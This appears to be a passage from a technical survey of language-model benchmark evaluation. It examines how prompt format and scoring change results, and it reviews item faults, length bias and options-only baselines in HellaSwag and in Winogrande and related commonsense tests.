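*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) found similar sensitivity in more recent models. It tested 12 instruction-trained models on 3,679 questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), using 26 set-ups. Twenty-four of these combined six option orders with four prompt formats, and the other two used cloze prompts. Gemma 4 31B scored 31% in one set-up and 89% in another. Four models came first in at least one set-up, although two of them did so only once, by margins of one and three questions.

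Parupudi also varied one choice at a time. On average, the share of questions that a model answered correctly every time was 60% when the option order changed, 40% when the prompt format changed and 31% when the scoring method changed. Option order, which evaluation rules usually fix, therefore mattered least, and the choice between a written reply and cloze scoring mattered most. All of these models were instruction-tuned, so base models may show a different pattern. In earlier work that Parupudi summarises, Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) changed the set-up behind a public leaderboard and moved models by several places. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reviews further evidence that option order, option labels and paraphrased instructions can change rankings.

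Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of this instability comes from the scoring rather than the models. They tested instruction-trained models on ARC-Challenge with 12 prompts, scoring them both by comparing the log-likelihoods of the answer options and by having another language model judge their free-form replies. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts with log-likelihoods, but had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points with the judge. For the four models tested both ways, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 with log-likelihoods to 0.92 with the judge, where 1 means that two prompts put the models in the same order. Human checks supported the judge. For 86% of a sample of 50 questions, Gemma's answers were either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12.

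This is good evidence that a model can know an answer consistently while its log-likelihood score varies widely. But the remedy is of little use for small base models, which often don't give a clear reply to judge. Judges can also be unstable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four recent models by the correctness of their answers on SQuAD v2, a reading test, and reworded the evaluation prompt in five ways. The rankings agreed little, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.18. This measure is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1.

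A large change in rank can also come from a small change in score. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, a typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst of 15 models were 0.242 apart. Some mid-ranked models moved several places, but only because many models had nearly the same score.

For base models, ordinary variations in wording may have little effect on the score if the rest of the set-up is sensible. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation and wording of their prompts, replaced three of the five solved examples, and did both together. Across five models and three tests, the average over the original and these three variants was never more than 1.4 points from the original score. All of these prompts used natural layouts and carefully chosen examples, whereas Sclar and colleagues drew layouts at random. The formulation,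 the number of examples and the length correction therefore deserve more attention than the exact wording.

### Which set-up is most useful during training?

Developers need a way to choose between these set-ups. Qian and colleagues, at the University of Oslo, looked for ones whose scores follow a sensible pattern as training goes on. The highest score is a poor guide, because a set-up can raise every model's score without making the models easier to tell apart.

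They used 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, which differed only in their training data. Each model had trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish, and the researchers tested 11 checkpoints of each on a total of 80 tasks in the four languages. They varied eight aspects of the set-up:

- the number of solved examples (none or five)
- the use of one prompt or several
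- the formulation
- the correction for length or commonness
- the measure, such as accuracy or the probability of the correct answer
- the rescaling of scores
- the way of averaging across tasks
- for written answers, whether the model always picks the most probable token or samples at random

Then they judged each set-up by three criteria. Scores should rise as training continues. The best model's final score should exceed chance by much more than scores fluctuate between the last five checkpoints. The ranking of models should change little from one checkpoint to the next.

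The choice of set-up can reverse a decision about training data. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models with two different set-ups. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −0.6, which means they ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, came first in one ranking and last in the other. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

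One set-up used cloze and accuracy, and the other used letters and the probability of the correct answer. The second is less sensible for such models, however, because OLMo-7B-0424 couldn't use letters on MMLU until it had trained on about four times as much text as these models had. The second ranking may partly reflect how quickly each kind of training data teaches a model to reply with a letter at all. A developer who hasn't checked this could plausibly choose either set-up, so the reversal is still a reason for caution.

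To find out which choices help, Qian and colleagues compared pairs of set-ups that differed in only one aspect. An option's win rate is the share of those comparisons it won, averaged over the three criteria. They repeated the analysis with three multilingual models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Option | Win rate, 2B models | Win rate, 7–9B models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
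| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze formulation | 76% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice formulation | 20% | 38% |
| Single prompt | 37% | 35% |

For small models, the probability of the correct answer was far more useful than accuracy. Accuracy rises only when the correct option becomes the most probable one, so a model can improve steadily without its accuracy changing. Prompts with five solved examples worked better than prompts with none in 70% of comparisons for the small models, and they also worked better for the larger ones. Zero-shot testing is popular, but it may not be the best choice for tracking a small model.

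The advantages of cloze and answer probability shrank for the larger models. The order of the larger models was more stable with letters than with the alternatives. Qian and colleagues call these differences suggestive because they had only three larger models, each trained differently.

They also warn that a set-up can do well on all three criteria and still measure a narrow ability, or miss differences that matter later. Answer probability could have this problem. It leaves out the wrong options, so it can rise just because a model has become better at predicting fluent text, even if the wrong answers have become equally probable. A steady, repeatable score is useful for decisions during training only if it also tracks the ability the developer cares about, and the Oslo study doesn't test whether it does.

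### Taking the better of two scores

The OLMES standard is to run every test in both formulations and report the higher score. This is because letters underrate a model that hasn't learned the format, while cloze underrates a strong model that could benefit from seeing the options. If both methods can only underrate a model, the higher score is closer to the truth. The rule also gives some protection against letter bias, because a model that always answers "B" will score near chance with letters, so its cloze score will normally be used. Gu and colleagues considered testing several option orders as well, but decided that the small gain in reliability wasn't worth the extra computing.

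The drawback is that the rule can compare one model's cloze score with another model's letter score. The table shows three comparisons from their results, with both models' accuracy in percent.

| Models | Test | Cloze | Letters | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B / Llama 2 13B | ARC-Challenge | 54.2 / 56.2 | 52.6 / 67.3 | 54.2 / 67.3 |
| Falcon-7B / StableLM2-1.6B | ARC-Challenge | 49.7 / 47.3 | 27.2 / 50.6 | 49.7 / 50.6 |
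| Llama 2 13B / OLMo-7B-0424 | Average of ten tests | 71.4 / 68.0 | 67.8 / 68.9 | 74.0 / 75.5 |

Llama 2 13B is two points ahead of Llama 2 7B in cloze but 13 points ahead under the rule. Some of the extra gap may be knowledge that cloze misses, and some may be greater skill with the format. The combined score doesn't show how much comes from each. In the other comparisons, the order of the models reverses. Falcon-7B leads StableLM2-1.6B in cloze but falls slightly behind under the rule, which lets StableLM2 answer by letter, something Falcon can't do.

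The same thing can happen within a single training run. As a model learns to answer with letters, its reported score switches from the cloze format to the letter format and starts to climb faster. On a graph this could look like a sudden improvement in knowledge, when the model has mostly learned the format.

Taking a maximum also favours lucky results. If a model is equally good in both formulations, the higher of two independent scores is too high by about 0.56 standard errors on average (a standard error is the typical random error of a score). For a model that guesses on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions, that is about 0.7 points. The effect grows with more attempts. When Qian and colleagues took the best of several prompts instead of the average, accuracy rose by 3.0 points even at the first checkpoint, when the models had learned very little, and by 5.3 points at the end of training.

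The rule is nearly harmless for the three older billion-parameter models. It picks the cloze score in 29 of 30 cases, and in the other, Pythia-1B on BoolQ, the two scores differ by only 0.2 points. Newer small models are less uniform. Qwen2-0.5B has a slightly higher OLMES average than OLMo-1B, 55.8% against 55.1%, but five of its ten scores come from the letter format, while all of OLMo-1B's come from cloze. It is safer to compare two such models on cloze and letter scores separately, and to be wary if their ranking changes between the formats.

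## What does HellaSwag measure?

HellaSwag is supposed to measure common sense, meaning a model's ability to predict what is likely to happen next in an everyday situation. Each item has an opening text and four endings, and the model has to pick the real one. In one item, a bearded man is talking to the camera and pulling faces. In the real ending he holds up a razor and starts to shave, while in one of the false endings he is eating on a ladder. A model could prefer the real ending because it has learned something about people who film themselves in the bathroom, or because the false ending would be strange after any opening.

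### Where the endings come from

HellaSwag replaced an earlier test, SWAG. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) took openings and true endings from video captions and used a language model to write the false endings. People scored 88% and the best models less than 60%, but BERT, a model from Google, soon reached over 86% after fine-tuning. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT had mostly learned to tell human writing from machine writing. BERT still scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled.

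For the new test, they used a better writer. The openings come from ActivityNet Captions, a set of video descriptions, and from WikiHow, an online how-to manual. The true ending is the text that followed in the source. The first GPT model, fine-tuned on each source, wrote the false ones, and a procedure called adversarial filtering selected the most deceptive:

1. GPT writes many false endings for each opening, and the program assigns a few of them to it (nine for ActivityNet, five for WikiHow).
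2. The program splits the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. A fresh copy of BERT-Large learns from the training items to pick the true ending.
4. In the test items, the program swaps the false endings that BERT rejects easily for others from GPT's supply.
5. The program makes a new random split and repeats the process until BERT's accuracy stops falling.

BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on false endings from SWAG's older generator, but it fell to roughly chance level on those GPT generated for ActivityNet.

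Such a filter can also select false endings that fool BERT because they are sensible. On ActivityNet, people at first found the true ending only 60% of the time. Zellers and colleagues therefore showed crowd workers each opening with six endings, replaced the false ones that workers found realistic, and kept the three that workers liked least. After several rounds, human accuracy on ActivityNet reached 94%. The finished test has 70,000 items, of which about 10,000 form the validation set that nearly everyone uses today.

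The first filter kept endings that BERT, a 2018 model, couldn't distinguish from normal text, and the second kept endings that made little sense to people. The endings that passed both were largely text whose strangeness BERT couldn't detect. A later model that can detect it could score well without knowing much about the activity described, such as shaving.

HellaSwag looked very hard when it was released. People scored 95.6% by majority vote among five workers, so a single person would probably score somewhat lower. After fine-tuning on HellaSwag's training items, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and GPT scored 41.7%. Zellers and colleagues extrapolated that, unless algorithms or hardware improved, reaching human accuracy would take more than 100,000 years of training on one graphics card. A year later, GPT-3 scored 78.9% without that fine-tuning.

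Adversarial filtering makes a test hard for models about as good as the filter, but the test gets easier as models improve. The HellaSwag paper included an early sign of this. BERT-Large scored 63% on WikiHow endings filtered with BERT-Base, a model a third its size.

### How many items are faulty?

The data-labelling company Surge AI had its workers check 300 random items from HellaSwag's validation set, and they found faults in 107, or 36%. An item counted as faulty if another ending was at least as good as the official answer, or if a reader could rule out a false ending without reading the opening. In an item about men playing lacrosse, the official answer has them running across the "ield" and trying to score. A supposedly wrong ending has them running around in a field playing lacrosse, which is at least as good and has no typo.

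*What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 validation items for faults. The 2026 revision, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a new prompt. The table gives the share of items with each fault.

| Fault | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors in at least one false ending | 39.4% | 68.6% |
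| Language errors in the true ending | 6.1% | 24.1% |
| At least one nonsensical or implausible false ending | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| More than one correct ending | 21.1% | 8.0% |

Both models found many faults, but their results differ widely in three of the four rows. Some of this difference must come from the different prompts. For the revision, two people also labelled 100 items. On language errors in the false endings, Gemini agreed with one person on 72% of items and with the other on 69%, while the two people agreed with each other on 73%. Gemini was therefore about as reliable as a person at spotting these errors.

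The other two labels are less reliable. The two people agreed only 40% of the time on whether an item had an implausible false ending, which is worse than chance given how often each said yes. The 85% figure therefore depends heavily on how strictly a reader defines "implausible", even though both models produced it. Any two of the three judges had almost no overlap in which other endings they marked as equally good. Chizhov and colleagues left that label out of their further analysis, and the 8.0% is best treated as a rough guess.

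The language errors also give away less than the table suggests. An item has three false endings and one true one, so the false endings have three chances to contain an error. If errors were spread independently, 68.6% of items would correspond to an error in about 32% of individual false endings, compared with 24.1% of true endings. That is a difference a model could exploit, but a modest one. (Errors probably cluster in certain items, in which case the rate per false ending is higher.)

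Small models' scores drop more than large models' on items with language errors in the true ending. Llama 3.2 1B scored 62% overall but 52% on the items where Gemini found such errors, while OLMo 2 32B scored 87% and 83%. A typo makes the true ending less probable, so a small model can get the item wrong by giving a higher probability to a false ending written in correct English. Part of the drop may instead occur because these errors are more common in the ActivityNet items, which are harder for the models anyway.

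ActivityNet supplies about a third of HellaSwag's validation items and a large share of the faults. Claude found errors in 95.7% of the ActivityNet openings, compared with 12.9% of the WikiHow openings. The ActivityNet openings are the original captions, so their errors must come from the captions or from how HellaSwag's creators processed them. Chizhov and colleagues attribute the errors to GPT, but GPT wrote only the false endings.

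In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 12 tests against 19 rules for writing exam questions. Every HellaSwag item they sampled broke at least two of the rules. Some of these violations probably reflect the type of task rather than careless writing, because one rule is to state the question clearly, and a HellaSwag opening is an unfinished text with no question in it.

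There is also some evidence that the right ending doesn't always stand out. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) tested three instruction-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks, with lettered answer options. The models were nearly certain of most answers on ARC and CommonsenseQA, but their confidence varied much more on HellaSwag. However, models generally do badly on HellaSwag when the options are lettered, so the format may have contributed as much to their uncertainty as the endings did.

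### Longer endings have an advantage

Researchers divide the log-probability of each HellaSwag ending by its length so that short endings don't have an unfair advantage, but Chizhov and colleagues found that this overcorrects. The first few words of any text are hard to predict, and later words get easier as the model has more context. A long ending contains more of these easy words, so its average log-probability tends to be higher. They found the same tendency whether they divided by tokens or by bytes.

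Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the true ending was the longest of the four, and 59% of the time otherwise. This gap doesn't mean that length inflates the overall score, because always picking the longest ending would be right on only 23% of items, slightly less than the 25% expected by chance. A bias towards long endings helps a model on some items and hurts it on others, but it could still distort a comparison between two models if it is stronger in one of them.

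### The test without the opening

If HellaSwag measures reasoning about a situation, a model should do badly when the situation is missing. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed models only the lettered options, after ten solved examples in the same format. LLaMA-2 70B picked the true ending 58.5% of the time, a better result than it got on ARC-Challenge or MMLU in the same test. They point out that, of the three benchmarks, only HellaSwag has right answers written by people and wrong answers written by a model, so models may be able to identify the right answer by its style.

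Another possible explanation, besides style, is that a model can sometimes use the four endings to work out what the missing opening was about. If three endings mention cookies, the opening was probably about baking. Three of the four models did better on HellaSwag when Balepur and colleagues asked them to guess the missing opening before answering.

Cloze scoring rules this out, and Chizhov and colleagues used it to test ten models with the opening deleted. They kept only the first words of the unfinished sentence, such as "the man", where an item had them. The table below gives their results for five of the models. The accuracies are sums of rounded shares, so they may be off by about a point. The last column gives the share of items missed without the opening that the model got right with the opening included.

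| Model | Accuracy with opening | Accuracy without opening | Same ending chosen | Wrong answers corrected by the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46% | 37% | 71% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 69% | 36% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 70% | 52% | 71% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 62% | 71% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 65% | 74% | 66% |

Llama 3.2 1B normally scores 62% on HellaSwag, and it scores 47% when given only the endings, without the context. Guessing would score 25%, so 22 of the 37 points by which its normal score exceeds chance can be obtained from the endings alone. This is a serious problem for using the 62% as a measure of common sense.

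Chizhov and colleagues put more weight on the fourth column. Across all their tests, models chose the same ending with and without the opening 68% of the time on average. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the opening with "Lorem ipsum" filler text. They conclude that the opening is not decisive in about 68% of cases.

A model may use the opening even when its answer stays the same without it. Suppose a model reads every opening and answers every item correctly, but could also pick out 65% of the true endings by their style. Removing the openings would leave 65% of its answers unchanged, although it used the opening every time. Qwen 2.5 32B comes close to this when it sees all four endings and writes its answer. It scores 92% with the opening and 70% without, and 70% of its answers are unchanged.

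The unchanged wrong answers are better evidence. On 26% of items, Llama 3.2 1B chose the same false ending both times, so the opening was there and failed to correct the mistake. It did correct 36% of the mistakes that Llama made without it, and about two thirds of OLMo 2 32B's. HellaSwag does seem to measure some use of context, then, and larger models make more use of it. (These repeated mistakes also make it unlikely that models are simply recalling memorised answers, though WikiHow's text is all over the web.)

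Researchers had this argument earlier about natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on only the second sentence did surprisingly well, and many people took this to mean that models trained on both sentences ignored the first. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested this by editing the first sentence so that the right answer changed. Models trained on both sentences mostly changed their answers to match. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) covered more tasks and found that such models may still rely on shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

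Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on shortcuts in the answer options of six commonsense and science tests, including PIQA and OpenBookQA. They built 820 questions in pairs that share the same two options but have different right answers, so a model that looks only at the options can't beat 50%. Their rankings of 12 models on these pairs and on the original questions nearly matched, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.9, so no model ranked where it did mainly because of shortcuts in the options. HellaSwag wasn't among the six tests, however, and its machine-written endings probably make it more vulnerable to such shortcuts than tests where people wrote all the options.

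### Changing the opening

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to running that check on HellaSwag. It rewrote 1,600 items in English and Chinese in seven ways each, producing 11,200 new items, and tested 41 models. Some rewrites only paraphrase the text. Others require the model to identify the reason behind an event, the right order of the sentences or the opening that best fits an ending. In the rewrites called scenario refinement, a small change to the opening makes a previously wrong ending correct. The table shows some of the English results.

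| | Original items | Rewritten items |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.5% | 38.2% |

People found the rewritten items no harder, but every model did worse on them. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, going from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters adds 22.5 points on the original items and only 9.6 on the rewritten ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the models don't truly understand the knowledge behind the questions.

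Flaws in the items weaken that conclusion. In one original item, a lady bends down and grabs a barbell, and the correct ending is that she lifts it over her head. In the scenario refinement, she changes her mind, and the new correct ending is that she "swings and lands in her arms". That is one of GPT's nonsensical endings, and a model with good commonsense could reasonably reject it. In the negated version, the question is what the lady will *not* do, and the same nonsensical ending is correct. Models averaged 9% on negated items, far below chance, presumably because they chose the familiar continuation despite the "not". Negation and scenario refinement together account for more than half of the lost accuracy in almost every model.

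The scoring method also contributes to the drop. Li and colleagues scored the openly released models by log-likelihood, even on rewrites whose correct answer is that none of the other four options is suitable, which cloze scoring can't assess. When the same models were given three solved examples and reasoned in English before answering, their average on the English rewrites rose from 44% to 62%. GPT-4o's result is easier to interpret because it wrote its answers, and it still lost 18 points. The drop therefore reflects a real weakness in commonsense, but for small models scored in the usual way, it also reflects flawed items and an unsuitable format.

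### GoldenSwag

The first version of the audit came with a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag. Chizhov and colleagues removed items with a faulty opening or a faulty true ending, language errors in the false endings, several good answers or none, or endings of very different lengths. They also removed every item that at least seven of their ten models answered correctly without the opening. This left 1,525 of the 10,042 items.

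On GoldenSwag, small models scored lower than on the full test and large models scored higher, which widened the gap between them. Without the opening, the small models scored below chance. The last filter would produce much of that result by itself, because it removed items that these ten models solved without the opening, so the same models would do badly on the rest. The result therefore doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone. Testing whether the subset resists shortcuts requires models that played no part in the filtering.

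GoldenSwag's small size also makes its scores less precise. For a model that gets about half the items right, the standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 on the full test. A developer comparing two similar training recipes may therefore prefer the full test, even though it has more flawed items. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a collection of tests for Finnish models, includes 1,000 GoldenSwag items, translated by machine and corrected by hand.

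### What the score is still good for

In 2025, Chizhov and colleagues argued that nobody should use HellaSwag in its current state. In their milder 2026 revision, they accept that the score can still help a developer tell a better model from a worse one, even if it doesn't measure what its creators intended.

Their own results support this. The ten models rank in almost the same order by cloze score with or without the opening, and only the two weakest swap places. This weakens the view that HellaSwag ranks models by commonsense, since most of the ranking stays the same when there is no situation to reason about. But it also suggests that the score tracks something real, probably how well a model has learned what ordinary English prose looks like. Small base models differ a lot in this, and the difference matters to a developer choosing training data. However, the ten models vary widely in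 quality, and almost any sensible test would put a 32-billion-parameter model above Pythia 1B. The agreement is therefore little evidence about how well HellaSwag ranks models that are close together, and whether its scores predict results at larger scale is a separate question.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger recommend reporting the options-only score next to the normal one. For HellaSwag, this takes only a second run with the openings deleted. Suppose a new mix of training data raises a model's normal score from 62% to 65%. If its options-only score also rises, from 47% to 50%, the model has probably become better at recognising natural text. If the options-only score stays at 47%, the model is making better use of the opening, which is much closer to what HellaSwag's creators wanted to measure.

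## What do Winogrande and the other commonsense and science tests measure?

Like HellaSwag, Winogrande is supposed to measure common sense, but its answer options are single nouns, which contain far fewer clues to the right answer than whole sentences do. Its items imitate Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two. The computer scientist Terry Winograd published the first pair in 1972. One sentence reads "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where "they" means the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both, so a reader has to know why a council might refuse a permit.

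In 2011 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. Conversations are hard to judge, but anyone can check which noun a program picked. The pairs also make the test harder to pass with a simple rule. A tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and turns it into a question. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun would give the same answer for both sentences in a pair, so it would be right for only one of them and score about 50%. To do better, a program has to use the word that differs between the two sentences.

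Even that word can give the answer away. Levesque's rules excluded sentences like one in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, which gives away the answer. Pairs that met all the rules were hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Davis wrote most of the collection himself, at about three pairs an hour. The usual version has 273 sentences, and by late 2019 a fine-tuned model had scored 90.1% on it.

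Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped develop the challenge. The paper concludes that it failed as a test of common sense. Davis and Morgenstern had assumed that a program would need commonsense knowledge to resolve these pronouns because people seem to use it. Language models apparently learned to do it from patterns in enormous amounts of text, while still making basic mistakes elsewhere.

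### How Winogrande scaled up the idea

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that models were exploiting flaws in the 273 sentences, so they built a much larger test, *WinoGrande*, to find out. They paid crowd workers to write about 38,000 pairs of sentences, with a gap in each sentence instead of a pronoun. To keep the topics varied, each worker had to use a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article. Three other workers then checked every sentence. A sentence stayed in only if most of them chose the right answer, they agreed that it was unambiguous, and the words around the gap didn't give the answer away. About 53,000 sentences passed.

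People can't easily see patterns that run through thousands of sentences, so Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote an algorithm, AfLite, to find them:

1. The program fine-tunes RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 5,000 of the sentences and uses another 1,000 to check it. It then discards all 6,000.
2. RoBERTa converts each of the remaining 47,000 sentences into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
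3. The program trains 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the right option from the embedding. Each one learns from a different random set of 10,000 sentences and is tested on the rest.
4. Each sentence gets a score, the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that didn't train on it.
5. The program deletes the 500 highest-scoring sentences, as long as their scores are at least 75%, and starts again from step 3. It stops when fewer than 500 qualify or no more than 10,000 sentences remain.

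The filtering left 12,282 sentences, about a quarter of the 47,000. In one deleted pair, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because one of them was very weak (very strong in the second sentence). A model can solve both by matching a negative word with the person described negatively. In one pair that was kept, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to work out who had less time to get ready for school.

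People scored 94.0% on the finished test, by majority vote among three workers. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after fine-tuning on about 41,000 sentences, most of which AfLite had removed from the test. When fine-tuned on only the 9,248 training sentences that passed the filter, RoBERTa did no better than chance.

Unlike HellaSwag's filter, AfLite only deletes items. Both options in Winogrande therefore come from people, so a model can't find the answer by spotting machine writing. But AfLite filters each sentence separately, so it often deletes one twin and keeps the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the remaining sentences have no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The higher figure fits the validation set, where 699 of the 1,267 sentences (55%) have no twin.

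Kocijan and colleagues also found faulty items still in the dataset. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the ___ were square, which gives away the answer because the sentence already calls the tablecloths square. In another, a doctor diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the test-taker must decide who had terrible nerves. Associating "anxiety" with "nerves" is enough to answer it, and Levesque's rules excluded items that could be solved by this kind of word association.

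### When both twins have to be right

A shortcut that ignores the changed word must fail on one sentence in every pair, but it could work on most sentences that have no twin. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore gave a model credit only when it got both sentences in a pair right, so guessing scores 25%. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on Winogrande's training set and tested it on the 568 paired validation sentences. RoBERTa got 71.5% of the sentences right but only 58.5% of the pairs.

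Some drop is inevitable, because a pair now counts as correct only if both answers are right. Twins have opposite answers, so a model that gets exactly one right must have chosen the same option for both, even though the decisive word changed. Combining the two scores shows that RoBERTa did this in 26% of the pairs. It got both sentences right in 58.5% and both wrong in about 15%.

The same model scored 78.3% on the full validation set, which implies about 84% on the sentences without a twin. Those sentences are apparently easier, and they make up more than half of the test that developers use.

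Elazar and colleagues also tested six models without fine-tuning. They filled in the right noun and hid the word that differs between the paired sentences, so the model had to choose between "large" and "small" in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too ___". The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 58.7% of the Winogrande sentences and 20.8% of the pairs right. Random guessing would get about 25% of the pairs right, though Elazar and colleagues call ALBERT's performance random. ALBERT chose the same word for both sentences in about three quarters of the pairs, so it seems to have relied mostly on which word was more likely in general.

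These six models predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so the result may not carry over to base models that predict the next token. This would be easy to check, because paired scoring only regroups answers the evaluation has already produced. A model that gets 55% of paired sentences right could get both sentences right in anywhere from 10% to 55% of pairs, and its ordinary accuracy doesn't show where in that range it falls.

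The same study also found evidence in Winogrande's favour. Elazar and colleagues gave the fine-tuned RoBERTa only the part of each sentence that contains the pronoun or gap, such as "because it is too large". It got 33.9% of the pairs right on the original Winograd schemas but 22.3% on Winogrande, slightly below chance. When they instead deleted both nouns from the sentence, it got 40.4% on the original schemas and 31.1% on Winogrande. They concluded that Winogrande has fewer exploitable patterns than the original schemas and is good data for testing models, though not for training them. However, AfLite used RoBERTa to choose which sentences to delete, so RoBERTa is the model least likely to find the patterns that remain.

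### Rewriting the sentences

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) rewrote Winogrande's validation sentences so that the gap comes last. The sentence about John's couch might become "John moved the couch to the backyard because there was too little space in the ___". It also dropped 82 sentences that broke the rules for Winograd schemas or contained errors. All 18 models tested did worse on the rewritten sentences. The table gives the accuracy of six of them.

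| Model | Original sentences | Rewritten sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 54% | 53% |
| OPT 1.3B | 60% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68% | 59% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |

Gevers and colleagues conclude that Winogrande overestimates how well models reason. Memorised answers can't fully explain the overestimate, because Pythia's training data contained none of the items, yet its larger versions still lost about ten points.

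However, moving the gap also changed the scoring. Nothing follows the gap in the rewritten sentences, so the program can't score the words after it as usual and has to score the noun itself. This favours common nouns and had already lowered accuracy on the original Winograd schemas. Gevers and colleagues prefer the new method because it measures the choice of noun directly, but they suggest the change in method may explain the drop. We can't tell how much of the drop comes from the scoring and how much from the new wording. Correcting for how common each noun is, as PMI does, would help separate the two effects.

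All three annotators accepted only 85 of a sample of 100 rewritten sentences. The comparison shows very little for the smallest models, because a score of 54% is only 4 points above chance and has little room to fall.

### Taking the question away

Chizhov and colleagues built their HellaSwag checks into a tool, BenCheck, and applied it to three other tests. One check deletes the question and leaves only the answer options. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 3 12B. The last column gives the share of its above-chance score that remained without the question.

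| Test | Chance level | With the question | Without the question | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 73% |
| Winogrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 0% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 74% |
| Global PIQA (English) | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% | 86% |

Winogrande is the only one of the four that Gemma can't solve from the options alone. Chizhov and colleagues attribute this to its single-word options. Without the sentence, the model has only two nouns, such as "garage" and "backyard", and neither noun suggests that it is the answer. This format almost guarantees that Winogrande passes the check. The partial sentences that Elazar and colleagues used were a harder check because they gave the model some of the context.

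Gemma's 58.9% with the question is surprisingly low, given that Gevers and colleagues measured 68% for Gemma 2 2B, an older and much smaller model. BenCheck probably scored the noun, as in the rewritten sentences, rather than the words after the gap. Its Winogrande figures therefore can't be compared with those in most papers.

Even with the usual scoring, the billion-parameter models that Gu and colleagues tested are at most about ten points above chance on Winogrande. Scores rise slowly with size, from 54% for Pythia with 1 billion parameters to 63% with 12 billion. A gain on Winogrande is harder to explain away than a gain on HellaSwag, because the answer options reveal so little about which one is correct. But small models' scores cover such a narrow range that a real improvement can easily be hard to distinguish from noise. HellaSwag separates small models much better, partly because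 recognising natural prose also raises their scores.

### How can a model answer without the question?

A test isn't necessarily broken if models can score well without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues gave models only the answer options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the models scored significantly higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The researchers then tested three explanations for this.

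The first was memory. They replaced all four options with the correct answer, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. They also tried leaving the options blank or out altogether. Almost none of these prompts beat the baseline, so memorised letters can't explain the result. (A model could still remember the text of an answer, which these prompts don't test.)

To check whether some options look right on their own, they showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so the models must also have compared the options with one another.

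Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing an answer directly. They examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 70B reached the right answer this way and one of the options could answer the guessed question. In 42% of these, the guessed question meant the same as the real one. The sample is small, but it shows that a model can sometimes recover the question and answer it properly.

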